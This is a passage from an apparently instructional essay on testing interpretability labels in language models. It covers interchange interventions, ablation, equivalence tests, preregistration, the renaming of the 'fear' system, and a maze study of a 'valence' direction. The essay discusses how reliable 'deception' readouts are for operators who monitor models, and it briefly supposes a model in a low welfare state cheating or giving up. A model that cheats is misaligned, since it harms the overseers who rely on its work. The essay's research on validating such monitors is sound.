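| Second entry only | (−1, 0), no push | (−1, 1), push to "yes" |
| Both entries together | (0, 1), push to "yes" | (1, 1), push to "yes" |

The swap works along the combined direction in both models. In the model with the dormant entry, it works by turning a difference in the ignored entry into a change in the dormant one, which never happens on real inputs. A researcher who tried only the combined direction would wrongly conclude that that model uses it.

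Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can be faithful even if it changes something that later layers don't use. The table supports them, since later layers don't use the first entry in either model, but the second model still carries the information in the combined direction. Swapping one entry at a time distinguishes the two cases. In a real network, the researcher can split the direction into the part that the next layer's weights use and the part they don't, and swap only the part they use.

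That check may not detect what Sutter, Yao and colleagues call parasite features, which join two directions that are both active but unrelated. They invented a rule under which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". They then used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a map of the activations until swaps along one of its coordinates produce the answers an algorithm predicts. In Pythia-1b, it found a coordinate along which swapping the values for masculine and feminine subjects switched the verb between "is" and "are". The model doesn't follow this rule, so the search must have connected a direction that distinguishes gender with one that controls the verb.

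A more plausible variable can fail in the same way. The team found a "carry" coordinate in Llama 3.1 8B that changed sums by ten, as the name predicts. But they could also train the method to change sums by other amounts using the difference between carrying and not carrying. Success with ten is therefore weak evidence that the model has such a variable.

Removing dimensions gave a clearer result. Llama got 99.1% of the sums right before the team projected out the two dimensions their method had found, and 98.8% afterward. When they removed two random dimensions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The 0.3-point drop is slightly larger than chance would suggest. But nearly half of all pairs of final digits require a carry, so losing the carry should have caused far more errors.

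As with the invented grammar rule, a researcher can run a control for any learned direction by repeating the search for a variable that the model almost certainly lacks. If swaps succeed about as often for this nonsense variable as for the real one, the real variable's successful swaps don't support its name.

### Backup pathways

Removing a variable may have little effect even if the model uses it, because another part of the network may do the same job. In the earlier example, nodes A and B both copy the input, and either can make the output 1. Setting only one of them to 0 doesn't change the output, but setting both to 0 makes the output wrong whenever the input is 1.

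A backup mechanism can also become active only after the intervention. *Parasite Features* cites earlier work in which language models compensated for missing components, and therefore treats the addition result as strong evidence, not proof. A model can compensate especially easily when the variable is removed in only one layer, because later layers can recompute it from other parts of the activations.

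After removing the variable, a researcher can check whether a probe still finds it in later layers. If it does, the researcher can remove it there too and compare the effect with that of random removals of the same size in the same layers. Another approach is to record the later components' outputs in an unmodified run and hold them at those values during the removal. The later components then can't compensate, so any change in the answer comes from the removed variable's direct contribution. This approach misses the variable's indirect effects through those components, so the two approaches work best together.

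### When any network fits any algorithm

The interventions so far treated a variable as a direction in the model's activations, which is a very simple way to locate it. Many researchers suspect that models store some variables in more complicated ways, and finding those would require a more flexible map from activations to variables. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without limits on the map, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm that solves the same task.

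The map φ turns an activation into a new list of numbers from which the researcher can recover the original. To make a swap, the researcher applies φ to the base and source activations, replaces some of the base's numbers with the source's, and reverses φ to get an activation that the model can continue from. When φ is a rotation, this is the interchange described above, carried out along one or more directions.

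The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, so each activation identifies its input. An arbitrarily complex map φ can then identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and assign its values so that every swap leads to an activation with the right output. The proof also requires that such activations exist at every layer, that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps and solves the task. These conditions are fairly mild. Because φ itself carries out the algorithm, a perfect match gives no evidence about how the network solves the task.

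Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such maps. They gave Pythia models sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy was almost perfect even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, it was almost perfect only in the fully trained model, and it rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task.

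To make the claim informative again, the researcher can fix a simple class of maps in advance, such as rotations, and report how well the same class performs on a random network. The researcher can also test the map on inputs not used in training. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's interchange accuracy was low, which suggests that it had memorised the training names.

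A researcher who uses only linear maps will miss any variable that the model stores nonlinearly, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to choose how complex the maps should be. Restricting the maps to linear ones is also not sufficient, because the maps that found parasite features were linear. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a variable is located. The researcher must also assign each concept its own part of the activations and show that changing this part corresponds to changing the concept.

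Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, respond to the proof differently. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is very complicated, but deny that finding such a map always explains much. In their view, a good explanation predicts what the system will do in cases nobody has tried. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, such as two matching shapes and two matching faces. If the child has a general variable for "same", they should also succeed with arrows pointing up or down. If the child fails with the arrows, the variable was at best "same shape" or "same face".

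This standard fits because we name a variable to know what to expect in new situations. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would still perform well on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency. An operator who relies on a "deception" readout needs such predictions far more than a perfect match on the original examples.

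### Does Gemma use confidence to abstain?

The best candidate for a positive result is an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, who steered Gemma 3 27B along a "confidence" direction. They built the direction only from questions that the model had answered correctly, so it can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They also balanced the option numbers and tested the direction on 500 new questions.

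Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering in one direction more than doubled this rate, steering in the other cut it by three quarters, and intermediate doses produced intermediate rates. If steering had merely damaged the model, abstention would probably have moved the same way whichever sign the vector had. The doses were moderate, at 1.5–6% of the activation's length, but this doesn't establish how they compare with natural differences in the readout.

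As steering raised the share of questions that Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on those answers fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. This drop also fits the name, since we would expect it if extra confidence led the model to attempt questions it was less sure of. But a greater willingness to answer, the alternative explanation raised earlier, would have the same effect. Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" direction could have a similar explanation, since abstentions made up 68–92% of the cases labelled "unknown".

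Another experiment by Kumaran and colleagues suggests a way to separate confidence from willingness to answer. They told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Abstention depended on both the threshold and the confidence they had measured beforehand, with one extra point of confidence offsetting about 1.8 points of threshold. They couldn't intervene on GPT-4o's activations, but the same instructions would be a good test of whether Gemma's direction represents confidence or willingness to answer. Raising the threshold should lower a readout of willingness to answer and leave a confidence readout unchanged.

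The main text reports neither a random-direction control nor a removal test, so the steering result shows that the direction can control abstention but not whether Gemma normally relies on it. If it does, setting the direction's readout to the average should make abstention follow confidence much less closely, while removing random directions should not. An interchange test, which swaps readouts between questions, would test the claim on individual questions. Gemma should often abstain on a question that is easy for it when given the readout from a hard one, and the opposite swap should make it answer.

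## Deciding what a negative result refutes

Suppose a researcher removes the "confidence" direction from Gemma 3 27B, and the model still abstains on the same questions. Gemma may not rely on this direction, or the researcher may have picked the wrong layer, tested too few questions to notice a change, or left intact a backup pathway that can do the same job. We can't tell from this result alone which explanation is correct.

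The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early 20th century. A hypothesis leads to a prediction only when combined with other assumptions, such as how the measuring instruments work. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, "but where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (Duhem, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). For a truth probe, the assumptions include that the researcher labelled the test sentences correctly, that the model understands them, and that the probe reads a layer where the information is available.

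### Verdicts on five common failures

A failed test can refute the label, narrow its scope, or only reveal a fault in the probe, the intervention or the test set. The table gives the usual conclusion for each of five common failures and findings that would change it.

| Failure | Usual verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The readout predicts no better than a simple baseline. | Faults the instrument. The test set couldn't separate the name from the baseline, so the name has no support yet. | Where the name and the baseline disagree, the readout follows the baseline. This defeats the name. |
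| The signal disappears when someone paraphrases the text. | Narrows the scope to the wordings that work. | A new probe trained on both wordings recovers the signal. This faults the old probe. |
| The readout responds to an irrelevant feature. | Defeats the name if the feature matters more than the named concept. | The response is small, or it disappears once the researcher removes the feature's own direction. This faults the instrument. |
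| Removal has no effect. | Narrows the claim from "the model uses this" to "the model encodes this". | The test was too small, or a backup pathway took over. The result is then inconclusive. |
| The effect is the opposite of what the name implies. | Defeats the name in the setting tested. | The dose was far outside the natural range, or the researcher had the direction's sign wrong. This faults the instrument. |

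How much a negative result counts against a label also depends on what the label implies. Failure under paraphrase is worse for "belief" than for "topic of the sentence", because a belief is supposed to concern a sentence's meaning, whatever its wording. Refuting the label on a readout also doesn't show that the model lacks the information the label describes. The truth probe in the secret-bit game had the wrong name, since it ranked lies above truths, but the model's activations still contained the truth.

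Removal results are especially easy to overinterpret. In 2017, researchers found a single neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text, in a network they had trained only to predict text. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes how another team later switched off this "sentiment neuron" and found the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. The result counts against the claim that the network depends on this neuron to detect sentiment, but the neuron may still track sentiment.

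Leavitt and Morcos also point out that switching off a neuron shows how well a network performs without something it had throughout training, but not whether it needed to learn such a neuron. To test that, they trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class of input. The networks mostly did as well without such neurons, and some did better. This is much stronger evidence that networks don't need selective neurons than any number of switching-off experiments could provide.

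### When "no effect" means no effect

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that an effect is absent, because the sample may have been too small to detect it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and in almost all of them this conclusion was based on a nonsignificant result. No sample can show that an effect is exactly zero, but researchers can choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out effects that large.

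The claim sheet for "confidence" already contains such a number. It says that steering towards low confidence should raise the abstention rate by at least 10 percentage points. Suppose the researcher runs n questions with and without steering, and steering makes the model start abstaining on a of them and stop abstaining on b. The average rise is d = (a − b)/n, and its 90% confidence interval is approximately

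d ± 1.645 × √{[(a + b)/n − d²] / n}.

The table applies this to three invented experiments.

| Questions | Start abstaining | Stop abstaining | Average rise | 90% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 3 | 4 points | −5 to 13 |
| 200 | 20 | 12 | 4 points | −1 to 9 |
| 800 | 80 | 48 | 4 points | 2 to 6 |

With 50 questions, the true rise could be zero or more than 10 points, so the experiment rules out neither. With 200, the interval excludes 10, so the prediction has failed. With 800, it excludes both zero and 10, so steering has an effect, but a smaller one than the claim requires. A researcher who looked only at statistical significance would count the 800-question result as a success.

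The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because only the upper end matters for this claim, and a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side. If effects in either direction would matter, Lakens requires the interval to exclude a lower bound as well.

The smallest effect that matters depends on what the effect is used for. For lower back pain, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a threshold of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, because that is where patients start to say they feel slightly better. For a deception monitor, the threshold could be the smallest gain in detection that would persuade an operator to install it.

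When there is no practical basis for choosing the smallest effect that matters, a replication can use the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. If the true effect is smaller than that, the original study was unlikely to find it, so its evidence was never very convincing. Lakens applies this rule to an experiment in which people who had seen organic food made harsher moral judgements. The original had 21 people in each group. A replication with 184 people found a difference of 0.03 on a seven-point scale and ruled out any difference larger than 0.384, the threshold set by this rule.

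Ruling out small effects takes a lot of data. A researcher needs about 70 observations in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of half a standard deviation when there is really no difference. Ruling out a tenth of a standard deviation takes 1,713 per group. Psychologists often can't recruit that many people, but a language model can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so interpretability researchers have less reason to settle for small samples.

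A narrow interval shows that results varied little between questions, but the test could still have missed an effect. For example, the interval would be just as narrow if the researcher had steered at the wrong layer. As a positive control, the researcher can run the same procedure on a variable already known to affect the model, such as the language of its reply. If that fails too, the procedure is probably at fault.

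### Tests that divide the rivals

A large enough test can still tell us little if the rival explanation predicts the same result. Bayes' rule, which Poldrack used to interpret brain scans, shows how much this matters if we substitute passing the test for brain activity, and the rival explanation for the absence of a mental process.

Suppose the only two possibilities are the name "truth" and the rival "familiar word pairings". All the figures here are invented. We start with a probability of 0.3 for "truth" and 0.7 for the rival, and expect a real truth probe to pass any of our tests with a probability of 0.9. The first test uses new sentences of the same kind as the training data, and a probe for word pairings would pass it with a probability of 0.7. A pass then gives

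0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 0.36.

The second test uses negated sentences, and a probe for word pairings would have only a 0.2 probability of passing it. After a pass on this test, the probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) ≈ 0.66. To calculate the probability after a failure, we replace each probability of passing with the probability of failing.

| Probability of "truth", starting at 0.3 | Same kind of sentences | Negated sentences |
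|---|---|---|
| After a pass | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| After a failure | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Six independent passes on the first test would raise the probability as far as one pass on the second. Batches of similar sentences are not independent, so in practice it would take more than six.

A failure is informative here mainly because a real truth probe would rarely fail. If the negated sentences were so awkward that even a real one passed only half the time, a failure would lower the probability from 0.3 to only 0.21. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would very probably have found any flaw that existed, and Coston builds the test of discriminant validity on this idea. Negated sentences severely test whether a probe tracks truth rather than word pairings, but not whether it tracks truth rather than "what most people believe", because a probe for either would reverse when someone adds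 "not".

### Fair repairs and rescues

After a failed test, a researcher can often keep the label by blaming an auxiliary assumption, and sometimes this is right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers then tried the same repair on Mercury, whose orbit also disagreed with the theory, and proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan did not exist, and the orbit remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

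Both repairs were fair because each predicted where astronomers would find something new, although only one was correct. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this a general requirement. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, a revised theory is acceptable only if it predicts more than its predecessor and leads to the discovery of novel facts.

Suppose a truth probe fails on negated sentences. Its defender might say that the probe works but the model misunderstands negation. If so, the model should also answer questions about these sentences wrongly, and the probe should work on any negated sentences the model does understand. This is a fair repair because both predictions could fail. Saying only that negation is a special case is a rescue, because it keeps the label without making a new prediction. The defender could also rename the readout "truth of affirmative sentences". This is honest because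 it narrows the claim, but the new label still has to explain the results on affirmative sentences better than rival labels do.

In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), Meehl advised repairing a theory only if it had already made precise and unexpected predictions. Newton's theory met this standard, but a "deception" readout that has only separated two sets of prompts from one laboratory does not. Without such a rule, researchers can keep repairing a weak theory no matter how often it fails. Meehl had complained in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978) that psychologists in the softer parts of the field seldom refuted or confirmed their theories and instead lost interest in them.

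### Committing in advance

Leavitt and Morcos similarly argued in 2020 that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and too rarely stated what would prove them wrong. To show how to do better, they took a claim about neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as curves, and strengthened it step by step.

In the first version of the hypothesis, selective neurons are the "foundation" of how a network functions, and nobody could say what would count against that. In the second, we should find such neurons if they matter. This is testable, but the neurons could exist without doing anything. In the third, switching them off should lower the network's accuracy. In the last, switching off curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. The last version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the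 network spreads the information over many neurons. If so, removing a direction for curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

Their advice has had some effect, or at least the field has moved in the same direction. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that researchers who intervene on models now state hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. It also sets a higher standard for claims to have found the internal cause of a model's misbehaviour, requiring a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success and failure.

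Preregistration can hold researchers to such criteria by having them publish a dated plan with their predictions, analysis and thresholds before they collect data. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study even if the predictions fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists preregistration and registered reports among the reforms that psychology adopted after its replication crisis. It also cites a brain-imaging project in which research groups reached different results from the same data and the same question, which shows how much results can depend on choices made during the analysis.

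Interpretability researchers can also retry a failed test with another layer, dose or prompt. If a useless readout has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A preregistered claim sheet would show any earlier failures.

Preregistration is harder to enforce here than in psychology, because a researcher can run most experiments privately in an afternoon and register the plan afterwards. Researchers could address this by registering predictions about an unreleased model, or about test data that another team is holding back. Preregistration also can't improve a weak test. A researcher could preregister the first test in the Bayesian example, pass it honestly, and still have little reason to prefer the label "truth" to "familiar word pairings".

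### Renaming the "fear" system

In a typical fear conditioning experiment, a rat hears a tone, gets a mild electric shock, and afterwards freezes whenever it hears the tone. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and others called the brain circuits behind this learning, which centre on the amygdala, the "fear system". In *Coming to terms with fear* (2014), LeDoux described that name as a mistake, because most people assume that a fear system's job is to produce the feeling of being afraid.

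Evidence from people had counted against that assumption. People who are shown threatening images too briefly to notice them react physically but report no particular feeling. One study found that a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain could still feel fear, which surprised the researchers and made headlines. LeDoux argued that this was surprising only to someone who thought the amygdala was the source of fearful feelings.

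These results narrowed what the name covers but did not refute the research behind it. The circuits still detect threats and control responses such as freezing. LeDoux proposed calling them "defensive survival circuits", calling the procedure "threat conditioning", and keeping "fear" for the conscious feeling.

Fanselow and Pennington (2018) argue in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages* that the evidence fits the old name better than LeDoux allows. They believe that a single "central fear generator", of which the amygdala is a major part, produces the feeling, the bodily changes and the behaviour together. The best-studied patient with amygdala damage, known as S.M., neither showed nor reported much fear when researchers brought out live snakes and spiders or took her through a haunted house. They argue that the patients LeDoux cites kept their bodily reactions as well as their feelings,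 so these cases don't show that one can occur without the other. They also worry that if "fear" means only the feeling, animal research could no longer study it, because animals can't report their feelings. LeDoux replies that animal research is still essential, because the circuits contribute to fear indirectly.

Bodily reactions without any reported feeling are harder for Fanselow and Pennington to explain. They suggest that conscious fear needs a stronger signal from the generator than bodily reactions do. This is a fair revision because their account can still be refuted. It implies that a person never feels fear without some bodily or behavioural response, and they know of no exception. In Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear*, a discussion among six researchers, LeDoux says that fear can occur even when some or all of these responses are absent. A clear example would favour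 LeDoux, but anyone who reports one would have to show that their instruments could have detected a response large enough to matter.

Part of the dispute is only about the word "fear". In the same discussion, the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs defines fear as a functional state that explains how an animal behaves under threat, distinct from conscious experience. On that definition, evidence about feelings can't refute the name "fear" for the circuits. Neuroscientists still haven't agreed on a term. Badarnee, Wen and colleagues (2025) use the newer one in *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, while *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning*, also from 2025, uses "fear conditioning".

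If a "fear" direction in a language model responds to dangerous situations but doesn't affect the model's choices, a researcher could follow LeDoux and rename it "danger in the text". The narrower name still needs a definition of danger that doesn't depend on the direction's readout. LeDoux's definition of a threat as a stimulus that elicits defence responses has a similar weakness, because threats then elicit defence responses by definition. The researcher could avoid this circularity by having people rate how dangerous each situation is before anyone runs the model.

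## A worked example: testing a "valence" direction in a maze task

Valence is how good or bad an event or feeling is for whoever experiences it. A direction that tracked valence inside a language model would matter for AI welfare, because it might show whether things were going well or badly for the model. In 2026 two teams looked for such directions by having language models play maze games. The first team found broad evidence for a valence-like label. The second ran most of the tests described so far on a similar direction, and a simple version of the label failed.

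### The functional welfare axis

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its actions and punishing others. To see what this changes inside a model, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (*How's it going?*, 2026) trained several models on a maze built from three emoji. Moving onto a ruler earned a reward, moving onto a card index brought a punishment, and a receipt was neutral. They chose emoji with no particular emotional associations, so that any link to good or bad feelings would have to come from the rewards and punishments.

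They then computed a direction for rewarded moves by taking the average activation on those moves and subtracting the average on all other moves, and did the same for punished moves. The two directions were almost exactly opposite. The team had included neutral tiles because, with only two kinds of tile, the arithmetic alone would have made the directions opposite. According to Han's summary of *How's it going?*, the result also held when they subtracted only the average for neutral moves.

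Both directions also had effects outside the maze task. Steering with the punishment direction made models describe themselves more negatively, keep going back over their work, refuse more requests and express more uncertainty. The direction also promoted words about failure and aligned with directions for negative emotions. The reward direction did the reverse. On maths and general knowledge questions, readouts differed between right and wrong answers, even among answers given with similar confidence. The effects persisted when the team swapped the rewarded and punished emoji, and when they changed the model family, model size or training algorithm.

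Steering with these directions also worked in models that had never been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "recruits" a functional welfare axis that already existed. By functional welfare they mean how well or badly a system is doing relative to its goals, as far as its behaviour shows. They make no claim about experience.

This is good evidence that the direction is general and existed before the maze training, but weaker evidence that "welfare" is the right name for it. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-8B that separates high from low stated confidence, work without backtracking from work with it, and correct from corrupted code. These effects overlap heavily with those of the welfare axis, but the paper calls its direction "value", meaning the likelihood that the model's current strategy will achieve its goals. Jhaveri, Johnson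 and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, object that Han and colleagues' definition makes functional welfare "too cheap" to attribute. A model that represents itself as failing might cheat or give up, and knowing that it is in a low state doesn't tell us which.

The original maze also couldn't separate valence from the prediction of a good outcome. When a move leads onto a rewarded tile, the outcome is good and a trained model probably predicted that it would be.

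### An unavoidable wind

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tested whether a direction measures the valence of the outcome the model has reached. They built a maze that separates this outcome from the expected one.

The maze is an 11 × 11 grid described in text. The model makes 15 moves, and the text shows only its location and the neighbouring tiles. One kind of tile adds 15 points and another subtracts 15. Partway through, a strong wind carries the model onto one of these tiles, whatever it does.

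In the announced version of a game, a message tells the model a few moves ahead which kind of tile the wind will carry it to. The unannounced version has no message but uses the same layout, wind and random draws for picking the model's moves, so the two transcripts are identical until the message appears. The message changes the information the model has and perhaps how it moves in the meantime, but not where the wind takes it, because nothing can stop the wind.

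The main model was Qwen3-4B, and the team repeated many of the tests on Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-oss-20B, all small by current standards. The "valence" direction is the difference between the model's mean activations for good and bad outcomes after the wind. The team used some of the 300 layouts to choose the layer and compute the direction, and held out the rest (102 or 200, depending on the experiment) for testing. A good test score therefore couldn't come from matching the particular maps used to compute the direction.

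After the wind, the basic game gives only the coordinates of the landing tile, so an unannounced model might be unable to determine whether it had won or lost points. To make the twins comparable, the game in the key experiment also gives the score change, either as a number (+15 or −15) or as a sentence. The team replayed the same recorded moves in every version and swapped which tile was good, so the location couldn't reveal the outcome. When questioned separately, every model always correctly identified whether the score had gone up or down.

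Both twins then have the same information about the outcome and differ only in how they received it. If the claim is right, neither the history nor the wording of the score message should affect the readout.

### Same outcome, different wording or history

To measure how well a direction carries over from one condition to another, Li and colleagues used the retained excess:

retained excess = (AUROC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUROC in the original condition − 0.5).

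Subtracting 0.5 removes the score expected from guessing. A value of 1 means the direction separates good from bad outcomes as well in the new condition as in the original one, and 0 means it does no better than chance in the new condition.

To test the effect of wording, the team computed a direction for Qwen3-4B from unannounced games with numeric messages. Its AUROC was 0.670 on held-out games of the same kind and 0.648 on games with verbal messages. The excess over 0.5 fell from 0.170 to 0.148, so the direction retained about 0.87 of it. To test the effect of history, the team computed a direction from announced games and applied it to unannounced ones, with numeric messages in both. The AUROC fell from 0.830 to 0.580 and the excess from 0.330 to 0.080, so the direction retained only 0.24 of the excess.

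| Model | Retained across wordings | Retained across histories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.61 | 0.34 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.97 | 0.55 |

Gemma's 1.61 is high because it comes from dividing by a very small number, since its original AUROC was only 0.579, close to the chance level of 0.5. When tested from verbal to numeric messages instead, Gemma retained 0.37 and the other three models retained 0.69 to 0.88. So the direction doesn't depend much on the wording, at least outside Gemma.

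The figure of 0.24 for Qwen3-4B overstates the history effect, because outcomes are harder to read in that model's unannounced games whichever direction the researcher uses. Even the direction computed from those games had an excess of only 0.170 on them, and the announced direction's 0.080 is nearly half of that. GPT-oss-20B gives clearer evidence of the effect. A direction computed from its unannounced games read their outcomes with an AUROC of 0.942, so the outcome was clearly available in the activations, but the announced direction reached only 0.711.

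The history effect also depends on how the game presents the score. With verbal messages, the two Qwen models retained about as little as before (0.25 and 0.26), but Gemma retained 0.68 and GPT-oss 0.71. All four figures are still below 1, which is hard to reconcile with a readout that depends only on the outcome.

### Swapping one sentence

Li and colleagues next asked which part of the transcript the readout depends on. In announced games played by Qwen3-4B, they replaced one sentence with the matching sentence from the twin game that had the opposite outcome, and replayed the rest unchanged. They swapped the warning in one comparison and the report of where the wind had taken the model in another.

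They measured the effect as a flipped fraction. If D₀ is the average readout for good outcomes minus the average for bad ones before the edit, and D₁ is the same difference after it, then

flipped fraction = 1 − D₁/D₀.

A flipped fraction of 0 means the edit changed nothing, 1 means it closed the gap between good and bad, and 2 means it fully reversed the gap. In one pair of games, the gap was 16.51 before any edit. Swapping the warnings changed it to −5.09, a flipped fraction of 1.31, while swapping the landing reports changed it to 14.92, a fraction of 0.10. Across all 300 layouts, one turn after the wind, the flipped fraction was 1.09 for the warnings and 0.18 for the landing reports. Six turns after the wind, it was still 0.60 for the warnings.

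This contrast is weaker evidence against the "valence" name than it seems. The edited games came from the basic version, which has no score messages. The landing report gives only a coordinate, and the next line of the transcript still gives the true location. Only the warning indicates whether the tile is good or bad. Swapping it could make a model represent the wrong outcome, and a true valence readout would then reverse too. The swaps do show where the readout gets its information in these games. The experiment with score messages provides stronger evidence against the name, because both twins receive a message stating how the wind changed their score. Swapping warnings in games with score messages would combine the strengths of both tests.

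### The approach of the wind

Once the model has read the warning, a readout of value should also show a growing gap between good and bad outcomes as the wind approaches. Many theories of learning discount future rewards, so an event counts for more as it gets closer. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, 15 points are worth 12.9 points three turns ahead (0.95³ × 15) and 14.3 one turn ahead.

Li and colleagues took the direction computed after the wind and applied it to the turns before the wind. In Qwen3-4B, the readout separated good from bad as soon as the warning appeared, and the AUROC then stayed flat until the wind. The average gap grew by 0.15 standard deviations over those turns. The gap can grow while the AUROC stays flat because AUROC depends only on the order of the readouts. For example, doubling every readout would double the gap and leave the AUROC unchanged.

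In games with score messages, the gap also grew in Qwen3-8B (by 0.41) and GPT-oss (by 0.12), and in all three models a discounted curve fitted the held-out games better than a constant gap. In Gemma, however, the gap shrank by 0.67. The support from Qwen3-4B is also fragile. When the warning came six turns ahead instead of three, the gap did not clearly grow (estimated change −0.14, interval −0.40 to 0.11), although the discounting account predicts a longer rise.

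The team also tested whether the valence readout helps predict the remaining return, which is the expected number of points still to come from the model's current position. They calculated this from the rules of the maze, so it doesn't depend on anything inside the model. They then predicted it from the model's position, the turn, the model's progress and a separate readout for surprise, with and without the valence readout. Before the main run, they had decided to count the valence readout's contribution as substantial only if it accounted for at least 10% of the explained variance.

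In Qwen3-4B, the full prediction explained 20.4% of the variance. The readout contributed 0.7 percentage points, or 3.3% of the explained variance. In the other three models, its share was between −0.3% and 1.6% (a share can be negative on held-out data), so all four were well below 10%. Before any maze training, then, the readout separates good winds from bad ones but adds almost nothing to a forecast of future points.

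### Steering works, removal hardly matters

Li and colleagues set the base steering dose to the amount by which a bad warning normally shifts Qwen3-4B's readout. Adding that shift in games with no announcement changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while each of eight random directions of equal length changed at most 1%. At six times the dose, the valence direction changed about half the moves and the random directions changed 3–4%, so the model responds to this direction in particular.

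But the bad warning itself changed about 41% of the moves before the wind, so shifting the readout by the same amount reproduced less than a tenth of the warning's effect. Removing the direction also had little effect. In the unmodified model, games with good and bad warnings differed on 31.3% of the moves before the wind. This fell to 30.3% when the team removed the direction at one layer, compared with 31.4% when they removed a random direction.

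Removing the direction changed 8.2% of individual moves, compared with about 0.5% for a random direction, but left the difference between good and bad warnings almost intact. A second test removed outcome directions at three layers and compared the probabilities of the four possible moves. The distance between the good-warning and bad-warning probabilities fell by 1.8%, from 0.2387 to 0.2345. The interval for this drop includes zero and extends to about 6% of the original distance, so the data also rule out a large dependence on these directions at those layers.

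The models may still depend on the direction elsewhere. The team intervened only at the last token before each move, while the warning stayed in the transcript, so later layers could have reread it from earlier tokens. Gemma also seems to rely on its direction somewhat more. Resetting the part of its readout that came from the warning reduced the difference between good and bad games from about 0.51 to 0.45, while doing the same with a random direction did not change it.

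Much of the evidence for the functional welfare axis comes from steering models, both with and without maze training. Results from Qwen3-4B show that a direction can pass a steering test while contributing little to the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

### What maze training changed

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on the original maze task, using the training code that Han and colleagues had released. After training, the lowest cosine between the rewarded and punished directions at any layer was −0.948, where −1 means exactly opposite. Han and colleagues had reported −0.947. Having reproduced the pattern they wanted to study, Li and colleagues repeated their own tests on the same layouts.

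| Qwen3-4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share added to the prediction of remaining return | 0.033 | 0.376 |
| Reduction in the warning's effect after removal at three layers | 1.8% | 19.3% |
| Moves changed by steering at the natural dose | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Retained excess across wordings | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Retained excess across histories | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Separation flipped by swapping the warning | 1.09 | 0.70 |

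The readout now contributed well over a third of the explained variance in future points, and the model's response to the warning depended on the direction far more than before. Part of the rise from 1.8% to 19.3% comes from a smaller starting distance, because warnings affected the trained model less. But the absolute reduction also grew, from 0.004 to 0.022.

Steering had become less effective, even though the model now relied on the direction more. Li and colleagues report that the trained model had become more predictable. Announced and unannounced twins with the same outcome made the same moves in 68% of pairs, up from 30%, and steering is less likely to change a move that the model strongly favors. A researcher who compared the two models by steering alone would have concluded that the direction had become less important.

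The readout still depended on history, though less than before. The retained excess across histories was 0.40, still far below the 0.97 across wordings, and swapping the warning still flipped most of the separation. The readout had become more useful for predicting points, but it still didn't measure only the outcome.

These results come from a single training run. A second run, with smaller batches and a longer schedule, changed the model less. Its readout's share of the prediction of remaining return was 0.088, with an interval that included the 10% threshold. Its rewarded and punished directions were also further from opposite, with a lowest cosine of −0.694. The second run may have needed more training, but we can't tell how typical the larger changes are until someone repeats the main run with other random seeds. The trained and untrained models also moved through the mazes differently,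 which may account for some of the difference in prediction.

### Which names survive

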